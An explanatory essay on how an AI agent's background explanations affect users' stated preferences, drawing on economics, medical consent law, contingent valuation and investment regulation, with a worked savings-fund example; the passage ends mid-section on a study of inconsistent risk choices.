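# Informed preference answers when an AI agent supplies the background: how explanation affects elicitation

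## What does an answer to a preference question show?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by asking questions or offering choices. Economists do it when they ask households what cleaner air is worth to them, doctors before an operation, and financial advisers before they invest a client's money. AI agents (programs, mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) now do it too, because they need some idea of what the user wants.

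An agent often has to explain the options before asking about them, because someone who has never compared two funds, for example, can't say much about which they'd prefer. The agent therefore gives a *background explanation*, meaning the facts, definitions and consequences that a questioner provides before or with a question. If this goes well, the person gives an *informed answer*, which is one given with an adequate understanding of the options and what follows from each. But the explanation may also bias the answer.

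Suppose an agent manages a user's savings and asks, "How much risk are you comfortable with?" The user says "not much". That reply is a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want or would choose. The agent uses it to infer the user's *type*, meaning the lasting tastes, such as tolerance for risk, that the agent attributes to the user and acts on. Here the type is "cautious", so the agent keeps most of the money out of shares for years.

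The reply depended on the user's tastes, their beliefs about the options, and how the agent asked the question, but only the tastes belong in the type. The relevant beliefs include how often shares lose money and how much. The wording matters because "risk" is a gloomier word than "growth", and the format may matter too, since a user may answer differently on a 0–10 scale than when choosing between two funds.

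### One taste, two answers

Suppose a fund will either gain £2,000 or lose £3,000 over the year, and a person judges it by the average outcome. If *p* is the chance of a loss, the average in pounds is 2,000(1 − *p*) − 3,000*p*, or 2,000 − 5,000*p*. This is above zero when *p* is below 40%, so the person accepts the fund if they think a loss is less likely than that.

They believe the chance is 50%, which makes the average outcome a loss of £500, so they refuse. The agent correctly explains that the chance is 10%, which makes the average a gain of £1,500, and they accept. Their taste hasn't changed, so an agent that read the refusal as caution was mistaken.

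It's worth seeing how large the mistake can get. Suppose that people differ in how heavily they count losses, so that a pound lost weighs as much as *w* pounds gained. Someone who judges by the plain average has a *w* of 1. A person refuses the fund when 3,000*pw* is larger than 2,000(1 − *p*), which gives a different cut-off for each belief:

| Chance of loss the person believes in | Average outcome | Answer of someone who goes by the average | Loss weight *w* that would produce a refusal |
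|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +£1,500 | accept | above 6 |
| 25% | +£750 | accept | above 2 |
| 40% | £0 | indifferent | above 1 |
| 50% | −£500 | refuse | above ⅔ |

The user belongs in the bottom row, where a refusal is compatible with almost any attitude to losses, including a fairly relaxed one. An agent that knows the true figure is 10%, and assumes the user knows it too, uses the top row instead and concludes that the user weighs losses more than six times as heavily as gains.

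When the user switches from no to yes after learning the true chance, that is an *information effect*, a change in an answer caused by learning a relevant fact. If the user already knew the odds and switched because the agent wrote "90% chance of a gain" instead of "10% chance of a loss", that is a *framing effect*, a change caused by wording, order or emphasis while the facts stay the same. The two look identical in the agent's records. They are also hard to separate in practice, because the agent has to choose some wording to state a fact, and that wording may also affect the answer.

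### Watching what people do instead

One alternative is to ignore what people say and look at their *revealed preferences*, meaning what their choices indicate they want. McFadden's *The New Science of Pleasure* (2013) describes the traditional view among economists that choices in the marketplace supply all the measurement needed. According to the summary of Fischhoff and Manski's *Elicitation of Preferences* (2000), a volume that brings together economists and psychologists, the economics profession mostly rejected elicitation and tried to infer preferences instead.

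Watching doesn't solve the problem in the example. A person who believes in a 50% chance of loss will turn the fund down with real money too. Economists themselves treat a choice as the product of physical constraints and beliefs as well as preferences, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* sets out, so a choice on its own can't say which of them produced it. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, works on the mirror image of the difficulty. Choice data can't identify a person's beliefs unless the analyst assumes something about their tastes, namely that a prize is worth the same to them however the world turns out. (This would be a bad assumption about umbrellas.)

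People's descriptions of their own preferences don't agree very well with their choices either. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight datasets with over 13,000 participants, who had rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and had also chosen between options for real money. Such choices are commonly used to measure a person's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount they value as highly as a given gamble. The ratings and the choices correlated only weakly, even after a correction for random error in both. Self-rated risk tolerance was more closely related to behavior in a paid test of altruism than to choices about risk. People with lower cognitive ability picked 0, 5 or 10 far more often than others did, which suggests that some answers on such scales reflect little more than a habit of answering.

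This counts against taking "I'm a 3 out of 10" at face value, but it doesn't show that paid choices are the better measure. Chapman and colleagues treat paid choices as the gold standard by convention, and other research has found that self-ratings are more stable over time. An agent estimating someone's risk tolerance has two imperfect measures that partly capture different things.

### How much agents make of one answer

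This matters because agents rely heavily on the risk question, at least in savings advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles, asked for a portfolio for each, and fitted simpler statistical models to find which client details predicted the allocations. For most of the OpenAI models, self-reported risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly counted. The weight was spread more widely across client details for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four.

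*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models' investment advice changes when a person's answer to a risk question changes. In a US panel survey that asked the same people a four-level risk question in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households, held every other fact at its 2007 value, and gave seven current language models each profile twice, once with each answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

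The survey question had the same wording both years, so the wording can't explain why 41% of people changed their answer. The remaining explanations are a change in tastes, a change in beliefs, or noise such as mood. The 2008 crash fell between the two interviews and could have changed what people believed about shares. But the average answer barely moved, and in a separate study, about a third of people shifted by two or more points on a 0–10 scale when asked again after six months without a crisis. The answers alone can't show which changes came from tastes, beliefs or noise.

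The audit can be used to estimate how much weight one such answer deserves. In the panel, the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.47, and facts like age and income already predicted 21% of the variation in answers. If the rest of the movement between answers is random error, an answer one level higher on the scale should raise the adviser's estimate of the person's true attitude by only about a third of a level: (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33. Five of the seven models instead responded about as strongly as they did when the researchers described the answer as very reliable, and the other two responded somewhat less strongly. The one-third figure depends on the assumption about error, and the full adjustment is right for someone whose attitude really did change. Still, treating a single answer as the client's settled character looks hard to defend as a default.

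### Is the preference there before the question?

So far we have assumed that the user in the example has a fixed taste, hidden by a wrong belief. People who study elicitation disagree about how often that's true.

On one view, people already have preferences and report them with varying accuracy. *Knowing What You Want*, a chapter by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, first published in 1980, calls it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning can bring out. If so, questions can measure preferences without changing them.

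Some experiments with AI advisers assume that answers report preferences that already exist. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants answered the adviser's questions on behalf of an investor described in a written story. The adviser kept asking questions until it judged that the replies covered a list of target preferences, such as acceptable risk. The researchers then scored the adviser by how well its profile matched the investor's. This is a sensible test of whether an agent can collect existing preferences, but it can't show what happens when people have not yet formed the preferences they are asked about.

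On the other view, the answer is often a *constructed preference*, which a person forms while answering instead of retrieving it from memory. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that a stored preference shouldn't change with the description of the options or with the method of asking, as long as the methods are equivalent. A large body of research finds that people's answers change with both.

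The best-known failure of the second kind comes from experiments with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of these experiments in a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players were asked for the lowest price they'd accept for each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot. Among those who had *chosen* the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they set a price and on the odds when they choose.

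The experimenters stated the odds, so ignorance of the options can't explain the reversals. The economists Grether and Plott listed thirteen objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They ran their own experiments to address these objections and still found reversals. A later study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed about 90% of the reversals to the change in method and 10% to circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers eventually eliminated the effect in markets with repeated play, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

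That last result limits how far to take the constructed view, since people can become consistent with enough practice. But someone deciding what to do with their savings gets few repetitions and very slow feedback. An agent that asked this person for a rating out of ten, then a choice between two funds, then a certainty equivalent might classify them as three different types. Slovic himself applies the constructed view only to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. For a familiar option, such as a coffee they have bought for ten years, users can presumably just report their preference.

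A position in between seems the most plausible for savings. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue that people build specific preferences out of more basic values, looking for cues as they do so in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. A user may have cared for years about not being poor in old age and still have no view about the £2,000/£3,000 fund until somebody describes it, and the description then supplies the cues.

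### What this means for a questioner who explains

If people already have preferences and report them when asked, an explanation changes only their beliefs. The questioner should then get the facts right, use neutral wording and record the answer. Any bias from the explanation is measurement error, which better wording can reduce. The more the user understands, the closer their answer comes to the preference they already had.

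If people construct the answer on the spot, no wording is neutral, because the choice of which consequence to list first and how many to list becomes part of the preference itself. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), compared designers of valuation surveys to architects rather than archaeologists. Payne, Bettman and Schkade, in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), extended the comparison by proposing a "building code", a set of guidelines against known faults in how people construct preferences. They add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is to design something or to predict what people will do. A savings agent usually has both purposes, since it helps the user settle on a plan and guesses what they'd want next time.

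The same problem arises in medicine. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if informing a patient helps to construct the patient's preference, leaving the decision to the patient doesn't free the doctor from responsibility for it. MacLean thought the doctor should shape the preference consciously but without dominating, through much more back-and-forth than is normal. He had no simple rules for this. Philosophers still disagree about which answer should count when an explanation changes someone's answer.

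Some recent work on AI agents starts from the constructed view. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) object that agents typically assume users already have preferences and ask them clarifying questions. In their small study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before answering. When people asked for an explanation, they went on to state a preference in 75% of cases. However, their formal model partly retains the older view. Each simulated user has a target item in mind from the start, and an explanation only makes the user aware of what they want. Within the model, an explanation can succeed or fail, but it can't change which item the user wants.

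An agent that explains an investment fund, gets a yes from the user, and then records the user as "comfortable with risk" may be recording the effect of its own explanation. Estimating the size of that error requires a formal model of the inference. The user has no reason to notice the error, because they learned something and answered honestly, and the agent acted on their answer.

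## What must a questioner tell the respondent?

An agent can't avoid the problem by explaining nothing, because a user with wrong beliefs gives a misleading answer too, so it needs a way to decide what to explain. People in four fields have had to write rules about this: economists who survey the public about the environment, doctors who need a patient's consent, designers of leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment, and investment advisers.

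Surgeons, survey economists and investment advisers want the answers for different purposes. A surgeon needs permission for one operation and doesn't infer the patient's general preferences from a yes. Survey economists infer the preferences of a whole population. Investment advisers are most like the savings agent, since they ask one person about risk and may act on the answer for years. Even so, the rules for the three overlap a good deal. The questioner should give the facts that could change the answer, describe a real alternative, check that the person has understood, and allow them not to answer.

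### Which facts?

Medical law answers this question unusually explicitly. Until the 1970s, most American courts that had considered the matter required a doctor to mention a risk only if other doctors usually did. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court rejected this rule. The patient, a young man, had become paralysed after back surgery, and his surgeon hadn't warned him of the risk. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and feared that courts would mistake a habit of saying nothing for a custom. They also objected that the rule let doctors alone decide what to reveal, when the decision about treatment belongs to the patient.

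The judges required doctors to disclose *material* risks rather than make "full" disclosure, because no doctor can discuss every remote risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably give it weight in deciding. Even a very small chance of death can therefore be material. Doctors needn't mention dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, such as infection after an operation.

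British law reached the same position 43 years later, in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The case concerned a woman whose doctor hadn't told her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The lower court had concentrated on the much smaller risk of a grave injury to the baby. The doctor testified that she routinely didn't mention the shoulder problem because women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The Supreme Court took this as further evidence that she should have mentioned it.

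Under the British test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Both conditions apply easily to the £2,000/£3,000 fund. Any reasonable saver would want to know how likely the loss is and how large. Most savers might not mind that the fund locks their money up for a year, but an agent that knows the user is buying a house in March has to mention it.

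Choosing which facts to tell a respondent is somewhat circular, because whether a fact matters to someone depends on their tastes, and the agent is asking the question to learn those tastes. The judges in *Canterbury v Spence* saw a similar difficulty. They thought doctors would ideally disclose whatever the patient would find significant, but that this would make them guess what was in the patient's mind. The reasonable person standard substitutes for information the doctor doesn't have, and an agent meeting a new user probably has to start with the same standard.

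Economists have reached a similar rule, but their reason is that an answer based on wrong facts doesn't measure what they want to measure. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the US government needed a way to value damage to places that most Americans would never visit. One method was *contingent valuation*, in which a survey describes an environmental program and asks what people would pay for it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of economists and survey experts whether the results were reliable. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) gave a guarded yes, with a long list of conditions.

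One of their examples is a chemical leak into a river. People's willingness to pay to prevent it should depend on how long the chemical takes to break down and what harm it does in the meantime. If a survey leaves this out, people's beliefs about the river will distort their answers, as beliefs about shares did in the savings problem. Pessimists will offer too much, and people who overestimate how well the river will recover will offer too little.

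*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) updated these conditions after two decades of further research. It recommends that a survey describe the present situation, the proposed change and how it would come about, as well as who pays, how much, how often and for how long. If the outcome is uncertain, the survey should usually say so, because otherwise people value the outcome as if it were certain. The paper also advises against words like "high" and "low" unless the survey defines them. The savings agent asked about "risk" and the user replied "not much", but neither term was defined.

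Accurate information can still mislead respondents. In a survey that Arrow and colleagues discuss, people offered as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. The survey had described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%". Respondents may reasonably have taken these to be about the same, so their answers may be less inconsistent than they look.

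The designers of patient decision aids have gone furthest in specifying how to present numbers. Decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites that set out the options for a medical choice, and the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) are the usual criteria for judging them. A panel of researchers, clinicians, patients and policymakers agreed on the first IPDAS checklist in 2006. It asks designers to give the chances of each outcome over the same period and out of the same number of people, and to frame them both positively and negatively, for example as survival and death rates. It also covers *values clarification*, which the other practices mostly leave out. This means helping patients imagine living with each outcome and asking them which good and bad features matter most to them.

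### A real alternative

People asked about one option compare it with something, and the questioner needs to know what. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, doctors must discuss the alternatives to a treatment and the likely result of having no treatment. Arrow and colleagues want surveys to remind people, just before the main question, of similar natural resources that remain undamaged. They also want surveys to remind people that money spent on the program can't be spent on other things. This second reminder should be "more than perfunctory, but less than overwhelming", though they admit they don't know how long it should be.

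In the savings example, the alternative can change the agent's inference a lot. At the true 10% chance of a loss, the fund is worth 1,800 − 300*w* to someone who counts a pound lost as *w* pounds gained. The previous section compared this with zero, so a refusal implied a *w* above 6. But if the user could get a sure gain of *A* pounds elsewhere, they should refuse whenever 1,800 − 300*w* is less than *A*, that is, whenever *w* is above (1,800 − *A*)/300.

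| Alternative the user has in mind | Sure gain *A* | Loss weight *w* that would produce a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at home | £0 | above 6 |
| Savings account | £600 | above 4 |
| Paying off a small loan | £1,200 | above 2 |
| Paying off a credit card | £1,500 | above 1 |

A user with credit card debt may refuse the fund because they would rather pay off the debt, even if they are barely more worried about losses than about missed gains. If the agent assumes that the alternative is cash, it will wrongly record that the user weighs losses more than six times as heavily as gains, even though the user knows the odds and has understood everything the agent said.

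The practices disagree about who should choose the alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court left much of that choice to doctors. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable*, the court held that an alternative counts as reasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the doctor's view of it. That test is close to the old test of professional practice, which *Montgomery* had rejected for the disclosure of risks. Doctors still may not mention only the treatment they prefer (Crown Office Chambers, *McCulloch*, 2023).

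This division of labour makes some sense for medicine, where patients can't be expected to know which treatments exist and the profession has its own standards. It makes less sense for a savings agent whose maker also sells funds. European investment rules offer some protection by requiring firms to consider whether a cheaper or simpler equivalent product would suit the client as well.

They also disagree about whether the questioner may lean towards one option. IPDAS asks for equal detail on the good and bad features of every option. Doctors may recommend one, and the UK Supreme Court regards it as the doctor's job to explain why she prefers it, provided she has made the patient aware of the case for and against each. Arrow and colleagues want surveys to lean deliberately towards low valuations, because people tend to promise more money than they'd pay. That is reasonable when the answers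 will set damages in court, but a savings agent that leaned towards caution in the same way would make its users seem more cautious than they are.

### Understanding and believing

Arrow and colleagues on the NOAA panel pointed out that respondents may understand what a survey tells them but not believe it. For example, someone told that a river will recover in two years may think that authorities always make these things sound better than they are, and answer as if recovery will take ten. Arrow and colleagues say that this person is answering a different question from the one in the survey, so they want interviewers to ask at the end which parts of the description respondents accepted, in a way that leaves respondents free to reject any of it.

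Johnston and colleagues also warn that many people answer survey questions without apparent difficulty even when they don't understand them well. An easy answer is therefore poor evidence that the respondent is informed. They ask for evidence of both understanding and belief, from both questions within the survey and earlier trials. As a rough minimum, they suggest four to six focus groups before the survey goes out.

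Doctors have a looser duty to take reasonable care that the patient is aware of the risks. The UK Supreme Court says they don't meet it by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature, but it didn't require them to test the patient's understanding. Designers typically test decision aids also, but they test them on groups of patients and don't examine each reader.

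European investment advisers have more specific instructions. Under the MiFID II directive and a detailed 2017 regulation that supplements it, a firm must find out about a client's knowledge, finances and objectives, including tolerance for risk, before it recommends anything. It must ask questions that clients are likely to understand and check for contradictory answers. Using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), tells firms not to rely too heavily on clients' self-assessments. A firm could ask what loss clients would accept over a given period instead of whether they feel comfortable with risk. For online questionnaires, ESMA suggests that firms consider pop-up explanations, alerts for inconsistent answers, and some access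 to a person.

ESMA's question is better than the savings agent's "How much risk are you comfortable with?", but it would hardly satisfy the economists. How large a loss someone should accept depends on how likely the loss is and what they might gain, and ESMA's question specifies neither. Two clients with the same tastes could give different figures because one imagines a good return and the other a poor one.

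### Permission not to answer

Opinions differ most over how to treat people who don't want to answer. Arrow and colleagues recommend offering an explicit "no-answer" option and asking those who choose it for their reasons, such as indifference or boredom with the survey. They note that close to a quarter of Americans will pick "don't know" on most attitude questions if a survey offers it, but will choose one of the other answers if it doesn't.

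Johnston and colleagues think a "no answer" option isn't always necessary. It relieves pressure on people, but it also lets some avoid the effort of thinking. Studies of yes/no valuation questions have found that leaving it out makes little difference, because those who would have chosen "no answer" vote "no" instead. People should still be free to skip a question or stop.

That finding reassures economists because counting undecided people as "no" keeps the valuation low, as they want it. But it is a problem for a savings agent, which may mistake an undecided user's "no" to the fund for a strong dislike of losses. An agent therefore needs a "no-answer" option more than a survey does, and it should treat that response as no evidence about the user's type.

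In medicine, under *Montgomery*, a patient can decline to hear about the risks of an operation and still have it. This respects the patient's wishes, but their consent then shows little about how they weigh those risks. European investment law is stricter about missing answers. A firm that doesn't obtain the information it needs to assess suitability is not allowed to recommend an investment, so a client who won't discuss risk has to go without the advice.

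### The savings agent's question

Here is a version of the agent's question that takes these rules into account:

> Over the next year, this fund has about a 90% chance of gaining £2,000 and a 10% chance of losing £3,000. The savings account would earn £600 with no risk of loss. You can't take money out of the fund until the year ends. Which would you choose? If you'd rather not decide now, the money will stay in the account.

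The agent's question includes the material facts, the chance of each outcome, the alternative, and what happens if the user doesn't answer. Before relying on the reply, the agent should ask the user whether the 10% figure sounds right.

Suppose the user says, "These things always do worse than they tell you", and privately puts the chance of a loss at 25%. The fund is then worth 1,500 − 750*w* to them, and they'll prefer the £600 account if *w* is above 1.2. If the agent assumes they believed the 10% figure it gave them, it will infer a *w* above 4. A quiz on what the agent had said wouldn't reveal the agent's mistake, because the user could repeat the figure correctly without believing it.

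However, the rewritten question tells the agent only how the user feels about this fund compared with this account, which is less than "How much risk are you comfortable with?" was meant to reveal. I think this narrower reading describes the evidence correctly, but the agent has to ask more questions before it can say much about the user's type.

### Does full disclosure overload people?

All of this adds words, and people have limited patience. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which people's choices became less consistent as the options grew more complex, and they warn that hard choices push people towards shortcuts. An explanation that is too thorough can therefore make an answer less informed. Arrow and colleagues add that people who sit through a demanding survey may become "specially instructed quasi-experts" who no longer resemble the public. This last problem doesn't apply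 to a savings agent, which only has to represent one person.

The UK Supreme Court considered several objections of this kind: some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear every risk, consultations are short, and fear of lawsuits could lead to defensive practice. The judges replied that patients may decline the information, and that a legal duty is needed so that hurried doctors stop to discuss the risks. They accepted that lawsuits would become less predictable. An agent is not hurried as a doctor is, but its user may have as little time as a patient, and a company worried about liability can easily fill the screen with warnings.

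Materiality answers much of the objection because it gives the questioner a reason to leave some facts out. At the true odds, the fund beats the savings account by £900 on average. A £10 charge would change the answer only for someone who was already almost indifferent, so the questioner can usually mention it later. But the questioner should state the chance of a loss at the start, because changing it from 50% to 10% reverses the choice of anyone who picks the option with the higher average return.

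The agent can give the remaining details on request, as happened with explanations in the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues. But people can only ask about what they know is in doubt. A user who is sure that the fund loses money half the time has no reason to ask about the odds. The British judges likewise didn't think a patient's failure to ask certain questions should excuse a doctor who ought to have known that a risk would matter to her. The agent should therefore volunteer the 10% figure, but can wait to explain how it was calculated until a user asks.

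## Does explaining risks and trade-offs change what people say they prefer?

In the savings example, the user switched from no to yes after hearing that the chance of a loss was 10% rather than 50%. The switch was guaranteed because the example assumed a user who would accept a 10% risk but not a 50% risk. Real users might already know the odds, disbelieve them, or turn the fund down anyway.

Researchers have tested whether explanations change stated preferences among patients, students and employees. In some experiments, people learned a fact about their options. In others, they noticed something about their own earlier answers. The explanations changed many answers, but they often changed people's knowledge more than their preferences, and they sometimes moved different people's preferences in opposite directions.

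### What patients learn and what they choose

Medicine has the most evidence. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, pools the results of 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, including joint replacement, cancer screening and heart treatment. Each trial compared people who used a decision aid with people who got usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

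People who used the aids scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than non-users and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 75% more likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, though the reviewers are less sure of this figure, which comes from 21 of the trials. Users and non-users regretted their decisions about equally. Consultations in which doctors used an aid lasted only a minute and a half longer, so the worry that explaining takes too long may be overstated.

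The result about values is harder to interpret than the result about knowledge, because an aid that asks patients what matters to them may influence their answers. The match between patients' stated values and their choices could then improve because they changed their choices or because they changed what they say they value.

These results don't show whether patients chose more treatment or less, because 71 different decisions have no common direction to look for. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) combines earlier reviews of trials on a narrower case, cancer screening. Decision aids greatly improved knowledge of cancer risks and the benefits of screening (odds ratio 3.36). If half of people would have known the facts without an aid, that would raise the share to about 77%. But the aids didn't significantly change how many people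 went for screening (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.13).

If 60% of people would choose screening without an aid, the estimate implies that 57% would choose it with one, with an interval from 50% to 63%. The trials didn't detect a change, but they can't rule out a fall of ten points, which a screening service would notice.

People might learn so much and still choose the same thing partly because a fact can be new and relevant without being enough to change a choice. Suppose a user thinks the fund's chance of a loss is 12%, and the agent corrects this to 10%. Someone comparing the fund with cash refuses it at 12% if they count losses more than about 4.9 times as heavily as gains, and at 10% if they count them more than 6 times as heavily. The correction therefore changes the choice only for people whose weight on losses is between 4.9 and 6. For users who started at 50%,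 the correction to 10% changes the choice for everyone between ⅔ and 6. Both groups would get the same mark on a knowledge quiz for learning the right figure.

Another reason is that changes can cancel out. Here are some invented figures for 100 people, of whom 60 would want screening if they understood it and 40 wouldn't:

| | Without a decision aid | With a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Screened, among the 60 who would want it | 34 | 52 |
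| Screened, among the 40 who wouldn't | 26 | 8 |
| Total screened | 60 | 60 |
| People whose choice matches what they'd want | 48 | 84 |

The total is unchanged, although at least 36 people have changed their minds. The number of matching choices has risen by 75%, the same increase as in the Cochrane review. A hospital planning its appointments could ignore these changes, but an agent acting for one person needs to know whether that person is among the 36.

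Explanations also add only to what people don't already know. In *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making*, a study of a decision aid about preventing heart disease, every participant knew beforehand that stopping smoking helps, but only 68% knew that a daily aspirin could. Afterwards, 95% knew about aspirin. The share who could identify the most effective strategies rose from 54% to 82%. These figures compare the same people before and after, so answering the questions twice may account for some of the gain.

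Decision aids usually combine numbers, descriptions and exercises that help patients weigh up what matters to them, so trials of whole aids can't show which part changed an answer. Deliberative polls, which measure public opinion on policy, have a worse version of this problem. The organisers send a sample of citizens balanced briefing papers, bring them together to discuss the issue and question experts, and ask for their opinions before and after. If opinions change, the cause might be the briefing papers, the experts or a persuasive participant. An agent talks to one user without any group discussion, so a deliberative poll would be a poor guide to how much its explanations affect the user's answers.

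### How much is a cinema worth?

Valuation surveys ask for an amount of money, so they can show how much an answer changed as well as whether it changed. Bergstrom, Stoll and Randall (1990), in *The Impact of Information on Environmental Commodity Valuation Decisions*, predicted how one type of information should affect what people would pay for an environmental good, then tested the prediction in a survey experiment. The answers changed as predicted, which is what we'd hope to see if people are simply valuing something they now understand better.

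Ajzen, Brown and Rosenthal (1996) pointed out in *Information Bias in Contingent Valuation* that a survey's description of a good often amounts to a series of arguments for it, even if nobody meant it to persuade. They had 192 students at the University of Massachusetts read one of two versions of an article about a plan for a campus cinema, then asked how much they would pay for it in extra fees each semester.

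In the strong version, the campus lacked adequate places to show films, and the new cinema would screen student and art films that commercial cinemas didn't. In the weak version, there were plenty of cinemas nearby, but it would be nice to have one on campus with comfortable seats. The researchers also told some students that the cinema would open in 18 months, and others that it would open in four and a half years, after they had left.

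Before any of this, the students had unscrambled a list of sentences in what they thought was an unrelated study. For half of them, most of the sentences were about helping people ("Sara likes to help others"). For the other half, most were about looking after oneself. Here are the average amounts they offered for the cinema:

| Opening date | Unscrambled sentences | Strong description | Weak description |
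|---|---|---|---|
| In 18 months | Helping others | $22.08 | $6.92 |
| In 18 months | Looking after oneself | $22.50 | $5.65 |
| In four and a half years | Helping others | $19.33 | $11.90 |
| In four and a half years | Looking after oneself | $11.24 | $6.63 |

Overall, students who read the strong description offered $18.79, against $7.78 for the weak one. The difference was about $16 among students who could expect to use the cinema and $6 among those who couldn't. The sentences had the opposite pattern, changing offers by less than 50 cents among students who could expect to use the cinema and by nearly $7 among those who couldn't. Ajzen and colleagues' explanation is that people examine arguments carefully when the subject affects them, and otherwise rely more on superficial cues and moods.

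The paper calls all of this information bias, but the label fits the sentences much better than the descriptions, because the two articles described different situations. Paying less for a cinema is quite reasonable when the area already has plenty of them.

The same study shows this more clearly with a second product, a gadget for blocking out noise. The strong version cancelled out sound and was far better than earplugs, while the weak version made a loud noise of its own and worked "nearly as well" as earplugs. Students who read that the gadget was for students offered about $26 for the strong version and $13 for the weak one, but students who read that it was for factory workers offered about $18 for either. The second group had apparently not paid enough attention to notice that the weak version was bad.

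The sentences are clearer evidence of bias because they contained no facts about the cinema. This was one experiment with imaginary payments, so the dollar amounts don't mean much outside it. But it suggests that incidental cues may matter most when a decision seems remote. For example, a 25-year-old choosing a pension might skim the agent's explanation and be swayed by something cheerful elsewhere on the screen.

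Ajzen and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a completely unbiased description. They suggest collecting answers under more than one description to see how much the description affects them.

### One year or ten

Investors get different impressions of the same fund depending on the period they look at, because most stock investments have bad years fairly often but bad decades much more rarely. People who are sensitive to losses and check their results often therefore see a lot of losses and may avoid shares. Economists call this combination of sensitivity to losses and frequent checking *myopic loss aversion*.

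Giving people more information doesn't always lead to better results. In the experiment reported in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), people learned about investments from experience. Those who got the most frequent feedback had the most information, but they took the least risk and earned the least money.

In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, Benartzi and Thaler (1999) also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns. Many people who at first turned down the chance to play a gamble several times accepted when they saw the distribution of total winnings and losses.

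With the £2,000/£3,000 fund, the difference between periods can be large. Suppose the user makes the same investment every year for ten years, with an independent 10% chance of a loss each year. If *k* years are bad, the total in pounds is 2,000(10 − *k*) − 3,000*k*, or 20,000 − 5,000*k*, so the user loses money overall only if at least five years are bad. The chance of that is about 0.16%, or 1 in 600. But the chance of at least one bad year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

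An agent could truthfully say either "you will probably lose money in at least one year" or "you will almost certainly make money over the decade", and the choice could change the user's answer. With cash as the alternative, someone who thinks about one year at a time refuses the fund if their loss weight is above 6, as before, while someone who thinks only about the ten-year total refuses it only if their loss weight is above 1,600. A fairly nervous user with a loss weight of 7 would therefore refuse the fund after hearing the yearly description but accept it after hearing the ten-year one.

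The ten-year figures follow from the yearly odds, so it's debatable whether they are new information. A user who was good at probability would learn nothing from them, but most users can't do the calculation in their heads. Even business graduate students made systematic mistakes when researchers asked them to estimate the results of playing simple gambles 5 or 50 times. For most people, then, the ten-year figure is new information, and a change in their answer looks more like an information effect than a framing effect.

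The shorter period is sometimes the right one to show. The user who is buying a house in March needs the one-year figures. Also, some users who plan to invest for ten years will panic and sell after the first bad year, so they won't get the ten-year result. An agent that had shown them only the ten-year total would have left out the experience most likely to make them sell.

### Showing people their own contradictions

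An agent can also tell users about their own answers, such as when two of them conflict. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried this with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions described a gamble in stages, and others described the same gamble with the odds already multiplied out. (A 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of a bigger pension is a 25% chance of a bigger pension.) Among the 237 students who attended both sessions, about a quarter chose differently in the two versions.

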